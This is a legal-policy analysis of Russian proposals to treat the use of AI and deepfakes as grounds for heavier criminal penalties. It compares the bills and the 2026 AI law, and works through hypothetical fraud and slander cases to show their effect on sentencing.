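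Kalinin also stressed prevention, which he wanted included in the government's plan to improve citizens' digital literacy. According to Парламентская газета, the Interior Ministry and its partner agencies were also preparing changes to the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers violations too minor to be crimes. The three criminal offences were examples from a longer list, so the finished draft may well include others.

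The 2024 bill would apply the heavier penalty when an offender uses a person's face, voice or biometric data, while the ministry's plan would apply it when an offender uses AI. The plan would therefore cover a hacker who uses an AI model to find a weakness in a company's server, even though he imitates nobody. It would not cover a slanderer who has a human impressionist record a fake confession, though the 2024 bill would.

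Парламентская газета reported that Senator Artem Sheikin gave the news service СенатИнформ some reasons for choosing these offences. He said AI can spread slander faster and more widely, make malicious software easier to write and simplify the preparation of cyberattacks. These arguments are mostly about scale and ease, and they apply at least as well to fraud, which is not among the three offences the ministry named.

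Sheikin's support was conditional on precise wording. He wanted the heavier penalty to apply only where AI had been a tool of the crime, its use was directly connected with the offence and it had increased the scale or the harm. He also wanted the authorities to decide how to confirm that AI had been used and that its use was linked to the crime. To make this possible, he called for better digital forensics, more trained specialists and closer cooperation between the police and online platforms.

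His condition about scale or harm would narrow the plan considerably, especially for malicious software. Programmers now routinely use AI models to write and correct code, and virus writers probably do too. Without such a condition, the feature could apply to most new malicious programs, and the higher range of penalties would become the normal one. Limiting the plan to named offences does not solve this problem, which also affects the Investigative Committee's much broader draft.

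However, the condition could be difficult to apply. Suppose a skilled hacker uses AI to write a program in two days instead of two weeks. The program is no more harmful than one he would have written by himself, so on a strict reading he should not face the heavier penalty. The case for the heavier penalty is stronger for an amateur who could never have written the program alone, because it would not exist without AI. A court would have to judge what each of them could have done without AI. The comparison is a little easier for slander, since a court can ask whether a forged video convinced people who would not have believed a written rumour.

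### Making AI crime an offence of its own

The Supreme Court's opinion left room for a separate deepfake offence, and a broader version was still under discussion in late November 2026. At a Moscow conference on the Criminal Code's thirtieth anniversary, Ekaterina Torkunova, a law professor at the Foreign Ministry's university, MGIMO, called AI a "super-effective instrument of crime" and argued that crimes committed with it should be a separate offence. She meant serious crimes in general as well as deepfake fraud, according to РАПСИ's *Торкунова предложила ввести отдельный состав за преступления с применением ИИ* (2026).

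It is hard to see how one offence could cover all of that. Its penalties would have to suit both a small fraud and a murder, or the article would have to refer back to the penalties for each underlying crime, which would have much the same effect as an entry in Article 63. Separate offences, such as deepfake fraud and deepfake extortion, would be more workable, but legislators would again have to choose which ones to include.

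Torkunova also asked who should answer for a crime committed with a self-learning algorithm: the developer, the user or someone else who controls the technology. She raised the possibility of treating AI itself as an offender, which would require a much larger reform than any of the bills proposes because the Code recognises only human defendants.

Another version would punish making deepfakes. Alikhadzhieva describes a proposal by R. I. Dremlyuga for a new Article 274.3 among the computer crimes, and says he is among the lawyers who favour a complete ban on forged video and audio. V. N. Sitnik objected to punishing people who use the technology without a criminal purpose. He thought courts would have to count the same conduct twice, for example by convicting someone under both the new article and the one on pornography.

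A complete ban would also catch lawful work. The phone company MegaFon has advertised with a digital double of Bruce Willis, and film-makers recreated the late actor Vladislav Galkin for a new instalment of a series. In November 2023 a Moscow commercial court held that copyright protected a comic video that gave an actor Keanu Reeves's face, and ordered a company that had used the video without permission to pay 500,000 rubles. Two higher courts upheld the decision. Parliament would find it awkward to criminalise making something that the courts protect as property.

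### How the lists compare

The table shows what each proposal would cover, as far as its published or reported details allow.

| Proposal | Offences named | What would raise the penalty | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 bill | Slander, fraud, theft, computer fraud, extortion, property damage by deception | Use of a person's image, voice or biometric data, real or forged | Pornography, hacking, slander of judges |
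| Supreme Court's opinion | Fraud, as an example | Use of a deepfake | No full list given |
| Vedernikov's remarks | None, though he mentioned the theft of money | Use of a deepfake | No text |
| Interior Ministry's plan | Slander, unlawful access, malicious software, possibly others | Use of AI | Fraud and extortion, unless the full draft adds them |

No offence appears in every row. Fraud is in the 2024 bill and the Court's opinion, but it isn't one of the ministry's three examples. Slander is in the 2024 bill and the ministry's plan but not in the Court's reported opinion. The August bill can't be compared because Ведомости named no offences in its summary of the bill.

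The lists differ partly because their supporters worry about different things. If the main danger is that criminals can convincingly imitate people, the list should include fraud, extortion, slander and sexual images, and leave out most malicious software. If the main danger is that AI lets one offender do the work of many, the list should include malicious software and hacking, but probably not a single forged photograph sent to a victim's husband. There is a strong case for including fraud either way, since a swindler can use AI both to imitate a relative and to call thousands of people, and it would be odd if the ministries' final draft left it out.

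## The case for defining deepfakes in other laws first

The government also objects to mentioning deepfakes in the Criminal Code before other legislation regulates them, whether parliament amends Article 63 or individual offences. It already held this position in 2024, when Russia had no general law on AI. Russia has had one since July 2026, so part of the question now is whether that law provides the regulation the government wanted.

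### Why the government wants other laws first

In its opinion on the LDPR bill, which Российская газета quoted in part, the government pointed out that the laws on particular fields, such as personal data or the media, do not regulate identity-substitution technologies. The government saw "substantial risks" that courts would apply the new provision incorrectly if the Criminal Code used the term without corresponding rules in other laws.

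The Criminal Code often depends on rules set elsewhere. It punishes drug dealing, but government lists determine which substances count as drugs. A driver commits a traffic crime only by breaking traffic rules, which are also set outside the Code. A judge deciding whether a retouched photograph was a deepfake would have no such list or rules to consult.

Russian courts have already described deepfakes in different ways. In June 2024 the Supreme Court's plenum, which issues guidance to lower courts, addressed them in a resolution on election offences. *Deepfakes* (Demkin, 2024) reports that the plenum understood them as misleading images, audio and audiovisual information, including material made with computer technology. In the Keanu Reeves copyright case of 2023, according to Alikhadzhieva, a Moscow commercial court called the technology an additional tool for editing video and denied that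 it was a way of creating one. A defence lawyer could quote that ruling against any criminal rule limited to material "created" with AI. Neither court was interpreting the Criminal Code, but the government's worry about inconsistent rulings is at least plausible.

### The opinions of July 2024 and August 2025

Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko referred the LDPR bill's sponsors to the government's opinions of 22 July 2024 and 22 August 2025. Парламентская газета does not name the bills those opinions addressed.

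The first opinion was very probably about the 2024 bill, which its sponsors submitted about eight weeks after the opinion. The government reportedly raised the same objection to that bill as to the LDPR's.

The bill behind the second opinion, issued in August, is harder to identify. It was most likely the deputies' bill that would have added AI use to Article 63. In May 2025 www1.ru, relying on the news outlet Baza, described a draft reply to that bill and said government departments were still approving it. They could have finished by August, but no confirmed document connects the draft with the August opinion, and another bill may have prompted it.

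The May 2025 draft also argued more broadly that the measure was premature because AI, and information technology in general, needed a systematic approach, and isolated amendments could create legal uncertainty.

In its reported comments, the government does not object to heavier punishment as such. It calls the bill premature, so it could still support the measure once the other rules exist.

### The AI law of July 2026

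The government's own bill, No. 1271570-8, became the first Russian law devoted to AI, No. 243-FZ. The June date in one report of its passage was indeed a slip, since Российская газета reported the first reading only on 7 July and РИА Новости reported the second and third readings the next day. The full sequence, with the later dates from Вести.Ru and the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), is:

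- 7 July 2026: report of the first reading.
- 8 July: second and third readings.
- 17 July: approval by the Federation Council.
- 26 July: official publication, with President Putin's signature.
- 1 September: entry into force of the general provisions.
- 1 March 2027: entry into force of the provisions on labelling, on developers and on "sovereign" and "national" models.

The law mainly concerns large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and image generators. A program counts as one if it performs intellectual tasks at or above a human level, can serve as a basis for other software, suits many different tasks and has at least one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Sovereign and national models are Russian-controlled versions that can receive state support. The law also defines AI technology itself, according to Interfax's *Russian president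 signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

Published summaries of the law mention no definition of a deepfake. Grigorenko nevertheless said on the day of the vote that the law created a legal framework for protecting citizens from deepfakes, and that the government was already working on measures to stop fraud schemes that use them.

The provision closest to deepfakes gives anyone who makes audio or video with a large foundation model the right, from March 2027, to add a notice that AI was involved. People could already caption their own videos, so the practical change is that large platforms must offer the option. According to Pepeliaev Group, this duty applies to sites and programs that let users create personal pages and share information, have content in Russian or another language of Russia, can carry advertising aimed at Russian consumers, and receive more than 500,000 Russian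 users in a day.

A swindler who imitates a victim's son will not label the call as AI-generated. Ekaterina Dashevskaya, a media specialist at a lawyers' association, told Izvestia that platforms do not have to look for unlabelled material either. Experts interviewed by the business news site BFM.ru thought voluntary labels might encourage self-regulation but would not by themselves solve the problem of deepfakes and fraud.

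#### What the government left out

In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published an earlier, broader draft that included content labelling and liability for deepfakes, according to www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026). www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that by late June the draft no longer included compulsory labelling and left it to later regulations to decide who is responsible for what a neural network produces.

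The law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the adopted text as a framework that mainly serves as an incentive to developers. It adds that a presidential council on civil legislation had criticised the original draft. According to aebrus.ru's *Russia adopted its first AI law*, people who break the new law will face liability in principle, but the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties.

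The law therefore fills little of the gap the government described. Its main category also fits deepfakes badly, because it depends on the model's size and versatility. Many programs that clone voices or swap faces do nothing else and have far fewer than a billion parameters. Парламентская газета reports that smaller and open models fall outside the law.

The definition of AI may be more useful for the Investigative Committee's draft, which refers to "artificial intelligence technologies". A court could now use the AI law to interpret that phrase, though the draft would cover nearly the same crimes without it. The definition might also help in applying the August bill if it covers AI technologies as well as deepfakes.

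The government itself does not seem to have considered the AI law enough. Grigorenko's statement that its position had not changed became public on 14 July, six days after the vote. He may have signed the response before the vote, but the government had written the AI law and knew what was in it.

### The Communist deputies' labelling bill

Bill No. 1317978-8, submitted on 17 August, would amend the AI law before its labelling provisions take effect. It would shift responsibility for labelling from users, who can now choose whether to add a label, to whoever provides access to a large foundation model. A company that offers a video generator would have to label every clip its customers make or alter, even if they object.

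The sponsors want to protect the public from disinformation and reduce crime committed with AI-made material, according to РИА Новости. They leave the format, content and placement of the labels to the government, Парламентская газета reports. Much of the bill's effect would depend on those choices. An on-screen caption warns someone watching a video, but a phone call would need a spoken notice. A hidden mark in the file would not warn anyone directly, though it might help an investigator afterwards.

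Even with well-designed labels, the bill would miss many criminals. It uses the AI law's category, so a small voice-cloning program would be exempt. Someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer could also leave the label off, because no company controls the output.

The bill also would not give criminal courts the definition of a deepfake that they lack. It would treat a generated landscape and a forged confession alike, since a large model produced both. The label would help a judge establish that AI had been used, but the judge would still have to decide whether the material was a deepfake.

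The Communist deputies' call to restore compulsory labelling looks unlikely to succeed. On 10 June 2026 the Duma rejected one of the 2025 bills on labelling synthetic video, No. 1069302-8, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information*. The government's own bill also lost its compulsory labelling requirement before the July votes.

### Demkin's case for light regulation

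Vladislav Demkin, a postgraduate at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, compared deepfake rules in Russia, China, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. He argued that Russia should regulate them lightly and ban deepfakes only in the areas that matter most to individuals and society. Lawmakers would have to balance the interests of the people depicted, the people who make the material, the owners of platforms and tools, and the state.

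China has detailed sectoral rules. Demkin explains that a November 2022 regulation requires services that make deepfakes to verify their users by phone number or official identifier, check that users have the rights to the material they upload, and label the output. Verification makes it easier to find an offender, but he thought it would lead services to process too much sensitive personal data.

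For Russia, he focused on whether a face or voice in a deepfake is biometric personal data. If it is, anyone who processes it needs the person's written consent and must use the state's Unified Biometric System. He concluded that it generally is not, because Russian law treats such characteristics as biometric data when someone uses them to establish who a person is, and someone who makes a fake video of a famous actor already knows who the actor is. The ordinary rules on personal data would then apply, and the maker would need consent or another legal ground.

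Permission is one question that sectoral law has to settle. It matters a great deal to an actor and to a studio that wants to recreate them, but much less in a fraud trial, where nobody doubts that the fraudster lacked permission.

Demkin was sceptical about general labelling. He thought a bank's automated phone assistant should not need a label, because a reasonable caller can tell it is software. He proposed an exhaustive list of cases that do need a label, and doubted that compulsory labels would help prevent deepfake crime. If he is right, the Communist deputies' bill would fail in one of its two aims.

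He wrote that Russia had no specific regulation of AI, but the 2026 law has changed that. The law's approach to labels resembles that of the COPIED Act, a US bill he described that would require services to let users label AI-made content but leave the choice to each user. He also suggested a special unit within Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. According to aebrus.ru, a draft government resolution would instead make the Ministry of Digital Development the main regulator for AI.

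Demkin's article, however, gives the government little support on the order of the reforms. He considered it "admissible and even desirable" to treat deepfake use as aggravating in certain types of offence even without an AI law, reasoning that deepfakes are highly deceptive, spread quickly and can be hard to refute or trace. He saw no need to finish regulating deepfakes before punishing their criminal use more severely, because he regarded them as tools for committing existing offences.

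### Whether the Criminal Code can define deepfakes itself

Supporters of the criminal bills can reply that the Criminal Code sometimes defines its own terms instead of borrowing them from other laws. A note to the article on unlawful access defines computer information, and another note defines a dwelling, which matters in burglary cases. Parliament could define a deepfake in the same way.

The LDPR bill describes the forged material itself, so on the reported wording it does not need the word "deepfake". The 2024 bill's title referred to identity-substitution technologies, but the feature it would have added to each offence referred to a person's "image or voice". The government's complaint about an undefined term therefore applies more to the bills' titles and headlines than to their operative wording, though the descriptions in that wording may still not be precise enough.

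Supporters can also reasonably reply that corresponding rules are unnecessary because the proposed penalties apply only to someone who has committed a crime, whatever the law says about deepfakes in general. If an actor licenses his digital double to an advertising agency and an employee there uses it to sell shares in a company that does not exist, the court doesn't need to decide whether the licence covered the video, because the employee has committed fraud either way.

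The government's argument is much stronger against a separate offence of making deepfakes, which some Russian lawyers favour. A court would need rules on consent, labels and artistic use to distinguish a lawful advertisement from a criminal forgery. Writing deepfakes into offences such as fraud, as the Supreme Court advised, avoids most of this difficulty. In the reported part of its opinion, the Court did not ask parliament to wait for other laws.

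A definition written only for the Criminal Code could conflict with later laws. Parliament might define deepfakes more narrowly in a law on the media or AI, for example by excluding forgeries made by hand in ordinary editing software. The same video could then count as a deepfake under the Criminal Code but not under the rules for the platform that published it. If parliament narrowed the criminal definition to match, the change would apply retroactively, because Russian law gives offenders the benefit of a milder rule. Courts might then have to reconsider past sentences.

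One way to reduce that risk would be to define deepfakes by their purpose. A 2026 conference paper from the Kutafin law university in Moscow, published by ib-bank.ru, says, as the government does, that the lack of a uniform definition makes deepfakes harder to counter. It adds that laws outside the English-speaking countries usually describe a deepfake as generative AI used for a certain end, such as misleading people. A definition by purpose would suit criminal cases fairly well, since courts already examine a defendant's intent, and it would exclude a retouched wedding photograph.

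Waiting does less harm than the bills' supporters suggest, because fraud, extortion and slander committed with deepfakes are already crimes, and the delay postpones only the extra punishment. But the government has given no date for the missing rules, and when it wrote an AI law two years after its first opinion, it dropped the draft's provisions on liability for deepfakes. The government could resolve much of its own objection by adding a definition of deepfakes to that law. The Communist deputies' bill, as its sponsors have described it, would not add one.

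## What each design would do to a sentence

The size of the extra punishment is clearest in a single case. A man clones a stranger's voice from online videos and calls the stranger's mother, a pensioner. Posing as her son, he says he has caused a road accident and must pay the injured driver that day. She transfers 200,000 rubles of her savings to an account he controls. He works alone and has no previous convictions.

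### The caller's sentence under present law

The caller has committed fraud under Article 159 of the Criminal Code, which sets the maximum prison term mainly by the size of the loss:

- **Part 1**, the basic offence: two years.
- **Part 2**, fraud that causes a citizen significant damage, meaning at least 5,000 rubles and a serious loss for someone of the victim's means: five years. It also covers people who agreed on the fraud beforehand.
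- **Part 3**, fraud involving more than 250,000 rubles: six years.
- **Part 4**, fraud involving more than a million rubles, committed by an organised group or costing the victim their home: ten years.

For most pensioners, 200,000 rubles is a significant loss, so part 2 applies. The judge can impose anything from a fine to five years in prison, including compulsory work or forced labour.

These are the ranges at the end of 2025. Лопашенко (2026), in *Тревожные итоги реформирования уголовного законодательства в 2025 г. (аналитический обзор)*, listed the articles of the Code that parliament amended in 2025. The list does not include Article 159, or Articles 15 and 62, which also affect the caller's sentence. No later change to the three articles is confirmed. An official explanation of an April 2024 law gives much higher loss thresholds, but they belong to parts 5 to 7 of Article 159, which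 deal with fraud between businesses and would not help this caller.

### With a new entry in Article 63

If parliament had passed the LDPR bill before the call, the cloned voice would be an aggravating circumstance, assuming the court accepted live sound as audiovisual material. The Investigative Committee draft would have the same effect, because the caller used information technology. Neither proposal would change the five-year maximum. If the caller denied everything and showed no remorse, the judge could already give him five years, and either proposal would only add one more reason to do so.

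The entry would matter much more if he tried to put things right. Under Article 62, an offender who turns himself in, actively helps the investigation or voluntarily repays the victim can receive no more than two thirds of the maximum term, which for this caller is three years and four months. Simply admitting guilt after an arrest is not normally enough.

The cap applies only if there are no aggravating circumstances. With the new entry in force, the caller could repay all 200,000 rubles and still face up to five years, so the entry could add as much as 20 months to his sentence. It could add up to two years in a part 3 fraud, and up to three years and four months in a part 4 fraud.

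The judge would have little control over this effect. A court can give a listed circumstance almost no weight in sentencing, but once it finds the circumstance, the cap no longer applies. Лопашенко counts a 2025 addition to Article 63 among that year's harsher measures, although it raised no maximum sentence, and the loss of the cap is a good reason to agree with her.

Losing the cap could also hurt victims. Repayment would still count in the caller's favour, but he could no longer rely on a fixed reduction, so the pensioner would be less likely to get her savings back. Offenders who sign a cooperation agreement with prosecutors and help expose their accomplices normally face no more than half the maximum sentence, again only if there are no aggravating circumstances. Losing that cap too would give callers less reason to name the organisers, which seems unwise because organisers are harder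 to catch.

#### When the cap has already gone

Many phone fraudsters would be no worse off, because another aggravating circumstance in Article 63 already applies to them. A previous conviction for an intentional crime usually counts as one. So does choosing a defenceless or helpless victim, a category that might include a very frail pensioner but probably not everyone over retirement age. Acting in a group also counts, but a court cannot use it if it is already part of the charge.

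The 2025 addition could also remove the cap. Лопашенко gives its wording as the use of "software and hardware means" of access to information resources and networks to which access is restricted. A caller who used a VPN to reach his victim on a blocked messaging service might therefore have lost the cap even without the cloned voice.

The new entry would therefore make the most difference to first offenders who worked alone and then cooperated, not to the professional criminals whom supporters of the bills describe.

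#### The category of the crime

Article 15 sorts crimes into categories by their maximum penalty. An intentional crime is minor if the maximum is three years or less, of medium gravity up to five years, and grave up to ten. The category affects the type of prison, when parole becomes possible and how long the conviction stays on record.

A judge who finds mitigating circumstances can move a crime down one category, but again only if there are no aggravating ones. The sentence must also be no more than three years for a crime of medium gravity, or five for a grave one.

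This would not matter much to the caller who took 200,000 rubles, because the parole rules and the length of the criminal record are the same for minor crimes and crimes of medium gravity. If he had taken 600,000 rubles, his crime would be grave. On a three-year sentence he could normally seek parole after 18 months, and the conviction would stay on his record for eight years after he finished the sentence. If the judge lowered the crime to medium gravity, he could seek parole after 12 months and the record would last three years. The new entry would prevent the judge from doing this, so he might spend six more months in prison even though his sentence was the same length.

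### With a deepfake feature in the fraud article

The 2024 bill would have added part 2.1 to Article 159, with a maximum of six years in prison, www1.ru reported. That is one year more than the current maximum for the caller who took 200,000 rubles.

The crime would also become grave, since six years is over the five-year limit for medium gravity. On the same three-year sentence, he could first get parole after 18 months instead of 12. As a first offender, he would normally go to an ordinary prison colony instead of an open one. The judge could undo most of this by moving the crime back to medium gravity, because a qualifying feature does not count as an aggravating circumstance.

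For the same reason, a caller who repaid the money would keep the two-thirds cap. His maximum sentence would be four years, one year less than under the supposedly milder entry in Article 63.

The comparison changes again if he agrees to a simplified trial, in which the court does not examine the evidence in full. This procedure has its own two-thirds limit, which applies even if there are aggravating circumstances. Supreme Court guidance allows the two reductions to be combined, giving two thirds of two thirds. But the procedure is available only for minor and medium-gravity crimes, and both the victim and the prosecutor must agree to it. Part 2.1 would have made him ineligible.

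The table gives the longest possible prison term for the fraud of 200,000 rubles, assuming no other aggravating circumstance.

| What the caller does | Present law | New entry in Article 63 | Part 2.1 from the 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| Repays the victim, full trial | 3 years 4 months | 5 years | 4 years |
| Repays the victim, simplified trial | 2 years 2 months 20 days | 3 years 4 months | Not available; 4 years after a full trial |

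These are maximum sentences, and a court can go far below them. A first offender who repays everything might well receive a suspended sentence under any of the three designs.

The 2024 bill's design is better suited to punishing callers who show no remorse, because only it raises their maximum sentence. An entry in Article 63 would leave that maximum unchanged, and callers who cooperate would lose the most from it. Supporters of the entry have not defended this result in their published remarks and may not have intended it.

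#### Larger frauds

Part 2.1 would have less effect as the sum stolen grows. If the pensioner lost 600,000 rubles, part 3 would already allow six years. If she lost 1.5 million, part 4 would allow ten, and prosecutors would have no reason to charge the milder part 2.1.

| Sum taken | Maximum now | With part 2.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 rubles | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| 200,000 rubles | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year |
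| 600,000 rubles | 6 years | 6 years | None |
| 1.5 million rubles | 10 years | 10 years | None |

The bill would triple the maximum sentence for a deepfake fraud that takes the price of a pair of shoes, but leave it unchanged for one that takes a pensioner's life savings. The sponsors could have avoided this odd result by also adding a deepfake feature to part 4, or by creating a higher sentencing range for large deepfake frauds.

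The August bill is not in either table because its text and penalties are unconfirmed. If it adds an entry to Article 63, its effect on this caller should resemble that of the LDPR bill. If it instead adds features to particular offences, its effect depends on the penalties its sponsors chose.

### If parliament adopted both designs

Suppose part 2.1 and the LDPR's entry were both in force. Article 63 bars courts from counting the same fact twice, so a court that used the cloned voice to convict the caller under part 2.1 could not also use it to take away his cap. If he repaid the money, adding the apparently harsher part 2.1 to the LDPR's entry would therefore lower his maximum sentence from five years to four.

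The Investigative Committee draft is harder to combine with part 2.1. A prosecutor could argue that the cloned voice and the telephone network are separate facts, with the voice putting the crime under part 2.1 and the network serving as the aggravating circumstance. A caller who repaid the money would then face the full six years. A defence lawyer would answer that the call and the voice were one act of deception. Courts might well disagree, because Russian legal scholars do not treat aggravating circumstances and qualifying signs consistently, as Gorbunova, Makarov and Matveev pointed out in *Aggravating Circumstances. Significance and Correlation with Qualifying Signs* (2015).

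Parliament could settle the point by stating that the general entry does not apply where the offence already has a feature for AI or deepfakes.

### Whether existing rules already cover the cloned voice

If the phrase "specially made technical means" in Article 63 covers voice-cloning software, the caller already loses the cap on his sentence under current law, and the LDPR bill would add very little in his case.

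The phrase probably doesn't cover an ordinary voice-cloning program, because its makers may have designed it for dubbing films or reading books aloud, not specially for crime. Software by itself also may not count as a "technical means". Parliament expressly mentioned software as well as hardware in the 2025 entry on blocked resources, which suggests that the older phrase refers to devices.

If a gang built a machine to place hundreds of calls with cloned voices and false numbers, it would look much more like a specially made technical means, even if some of its parts came from a shop. A model trained only to imitate one victim's son is less clear, because it was made for the crime but is still software. There is no confirmed ruling on either, so the existing entry is a doubtful substitute for a new one.

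#### Computer fraud and theft from an account

The caller committed ordinary fraud, not computer fraud under Article 159.6, because he deceived a person into making a genuine transfer and did not interfere with the bank's data or systems. Under 2017 Supreme Court guidance, deception through fake websites or email is also ordinary fraud.

Suppose instead that the pensioner reads out a code from her bank and the caller uses it to move the money himself. Under the same guidance he has committed theft from a bank account, which carries up to six years even if the sum is small. His maximum is a year higher because he made the transfer, although the cloned voice and the loss are the same.

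This makes the six years in the 2024 bill look less arbitrary, because the bill would have raised the penalty for deepfake fraud to the level the Code already sets for theft from an account. Some deepfake cases can already carry the same maximum under provisions that do not mention deepfakes.

Alikhadzhieva describes a method in which the offender tells a bank that he has lost his phone and SIM card, then uses a deepfake on a video call to pass as the customer. Once the bank has linked a new number to the account, he takes the money and borrows more in the victim's name. No single article clearly covers this, and prosecutors might consider theft, computer fraud and loan fraud. The 2024 bill would have added its feature to theft and computer fraud but not to loan fraud, so part of the scheme could have escaped the heavier penalty. An advantage of the general design is that an entry in Article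 63 would apply whichever article prosecutors chose.

### A small fraud in which AI hardly mattered

After the Investigative Committee announced its draft, journalists at BFM.ru asked how it might affect ordinary people who use the listed technologies every day.

For example, a student with no criminal record might advertise a second-hand phone that he does not own and ask a chatbot to correct the spelling in the advertisement. A buyer then sends him 4,000 rubles, and would have done so even if the spelling had not been corrected.

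This is fraud under part 1 because the loss is below 5,000 rubles. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, but Article 56 of the Code generally bars courts from imprisoning a first offender for a minor crime unless there is an aggravating circumstance. Under present law the student therefore faces a fine, compulsory work or another milder penalty. Forced labour is probably possible too, since Лопашенко explains that a 2025 reform made it a fully independent punishment instead of an alternative to prison.

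The Investigative Committee draft would remove that protection. The student used an AI model, which the quoted wording covers, so a court could send him to prison for up to two years. Returning the money would no longer entitle him to the two-thirds cap. The wording would cover him even without the chatbot, because he advertised on the internet. It is formally correct that an aggravating circumstance does not raise the maximum, but saying so is misleading for a first offender like him.

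The LDPR bill would not cover the student's use of the chatbot, since corrected text is not a forged recording or image. But suppose the student also used an image generator to make a profile picture of a friendly-looking woman for his seller's account. According to Российская газета, the bill covers electronic images of invented people, so the picture could make a prison sentence possible even if the buyer barely noticed it.

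The 2024 bill would probably not apply to the invented woman, but it might apply if the student copied a real woman's photograph from social media, without using AI at all. He would then fall under part 2.1, and his crime would be grave. The longest prison terms he could face are:

| What the student uses | Present law | LDPR bill | Investigative Committee draft | 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
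| A chatbot to correct the advertisement | No prison | No prison | 2 years | No prison |
| An AI-made picture of an invented woman | No prison | 2 years | 2 years | Probably no prison |
| A real photograph of a stranger | No prison | No prison | 2 years | 6 years |

No sensible judge would give the student six years, and few would send him to prison at all. But if he were imprisoned for a grave crime, his criminal record would last longer. He also could no longer have the case closed by making peace with the buyer, which the Code allows for first offenders in less serious cases. A judge could choose to move the crime down a category, which might restore that option.

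Bastrykin said courts would consider the real role of the technology, but this would protect the student only if it were in the bill's text. If the bill had a clause like the one on drunkenness, a court could decide not to count the chatbot, and the cap and the bar on prison would both remain. Парламентская газета reported Senator Sheikin's condition that AI must have increased the scale or the harm. That condition would have a similar effect in the cases of the chatbot and the invented woman. To protect the student who copied a real photograph, the 2024 bill would need a different correction, limiting its new feature to forged images and voices.

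## Whether the wording is clear and the use of AI can be proved

Whether the student with the second-hand phone faces prison could depend on how a bill describes the technology he used. Courts would see many cases like his, because phones, photo editors and office programs now apply AI in the background. Under a good rule, judges would know which of these uses count, and prosecutors would be able to prove them. These aims conflict, because the proposals that require the least proof also cover the most people.

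### Five borderline cases

In each case below, a court has convicted someone, and the only open question is whether the technology involved brings that person under the proposed rule. The answers are based on the rule's published or reported wording.

| Case | LDPR bill | Investigative Committee draft | 2024 bill | Interior Ministry's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler has a chatbot polish a letter that imitates a bank, and customers send him money | No | Yes | No | No, unless the ministry adds fraud |
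| A woman posts a real photo of a neighbour, which her phone has sharpened with AI, and falsely calls him a convicted thief | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a literal reading |
| A man who keeps a VPN on all day sells a bicycle he does not own on an unblocked Russian site | No | Yes | No | No |
| A comedian makes an AI video of a governor singing about potholes, and a court convicts her of insulting an official | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless the ministry adds insult |
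| A man cuts up a real recording by hand so that his manager seems to admit taking bribes, and posts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Investigative Committee draft is in one sense the clearest of the four, because the answer under it is always yes. The rule against counting a fact twice might still help the two slanderers, since the slander article already sets a higher penalty range for slander spread online, but it would not help the other three.

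The neighbour's photo is the difficult case for the Interior Ministry because the woman did not choose to use AI and her caption caused all the harm. Senator Sheikin would require AI to have actually been the instrument of the offence, which would exclude her, but the ministry has not published a text with that condition. The 2024 bill would cover her because it counts real images of the victim as well as forged ones.

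Three of the proposals don't cover the bicycle seller, but the 2025 entry in Article 63 on access to restricted resources might already apply to him. A prosecutor who read it literally could argue that it covers his use of a VPN, whatever site he visited. The more natural reading is that the blocked resource has to play some part in the crime.

The LDPR bill handles the first three cases sensibly but the comedian's badly. The reported wording covers her video because it shows a governor doing something he never did, even though no viewer could have believed it. Parliament could exclude her by requiring intent to make people believe the material is real. The bill would have little practical effect on her, since the article on insulting officials carries no prison term, but satire can also lead to charges under harsher articles.

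Whether the LDPR bill covers a recording edited by hand depends on its wording, which newspapers reported differently. Парламентская газета quoted the bill as covering AI "or other technical means", while Российская газета described only materials created with AI. Under the second version, the man who edited by hand would not be covered, although his forgery might be more convincing than a poor deepfake.

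### Ordinary users and the first VPN verdicts

Russia recently added an everyday technology, circumvention tools such as VPNs, to Article 63, with effect from 1 September 2025. As parliament was adopting the change that July, Human Rights Watch's *Russia Clamps Down on Online Searches* (2025) noted that the law already prohibited VPNs from giving access to blocked sites, but that individual users had not faced legal consequences.

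The first two known verdicts followed within months. According to Meduza's *Russian courts begin treating VPN use as aggravating circumstance in drug cases* (2026), which relied on the independent outlet Verstka, a court in Novomoskovsk sentenced a man on 19 December 2025 to one year and eight months in prison for acquiring a large quantity of drugs. He had used a circumvention tool to find the drug online, and he pleaded guilty. In February 2026 a court in Ukhta gave another buyer a three-year suspended sentence on the same charge. Both courts treated the use of a circumvention tool as an aggravating circumstance.

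Both defendants were guilty of a crime whatever software they used. But neither was a hacker or an organiser, and each had used the tool to reach a shop. It is unclear from the published part of one verdict whether the tool was a VPN or something else, such as the Tor browser, because the court repeated the general phrase from the Code. A court applying the Investigative Committee draft could likewise repeat "information and communication technologies", a phrase that would cover nearly any device with a screen.

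*Trends in Criminal and Criminal Procedure Legislation and Practice* (2026), by the Russian law firm EPAM, treats the VPN entry as part of a wider trend. It notes that in 2025 parliament continued to criminalise actions that had previously counted only as ways of committing or hiding a crime. Its other examples are the trade in SIM cards, account credentials and electronic means of payment. Those are separate offences that someone has to commit deliberately, whereas people fall under an entry in Article 63 through common habits.

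After the Investigative Committee announced its draft, the independent outlet NeMoskva (2026) pointed out that investigators want heavier sentences for criminals who use neural networks while relying on neural networks themselves. This is a weak objection, since police can have good reason to use tools that make a crime more serious, such as guns. It does show how ordinary the technology has become for both investigators and criminals.

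Andrei Knyazev, who heads a Moscow lawyers' association, told Вести.Ру that the change would probably help, but that it would help more if the police set up specialist units and recruited young people able to fight this kind of crime. He also said that many of the offenders are abroad. A longer sentence does nothing about a caller whom investigators cannot identify or reach, so his argument for better policing is more persuasive than his support for the change.

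The extra punishment could still be disproportionate even if, as the deputies say, only criminal use of AI counts. Alexander Tolmachev warned offenders in an interview with Life.ru that using AI, neural networks, proxies "and so on" would make their sentences heavier.

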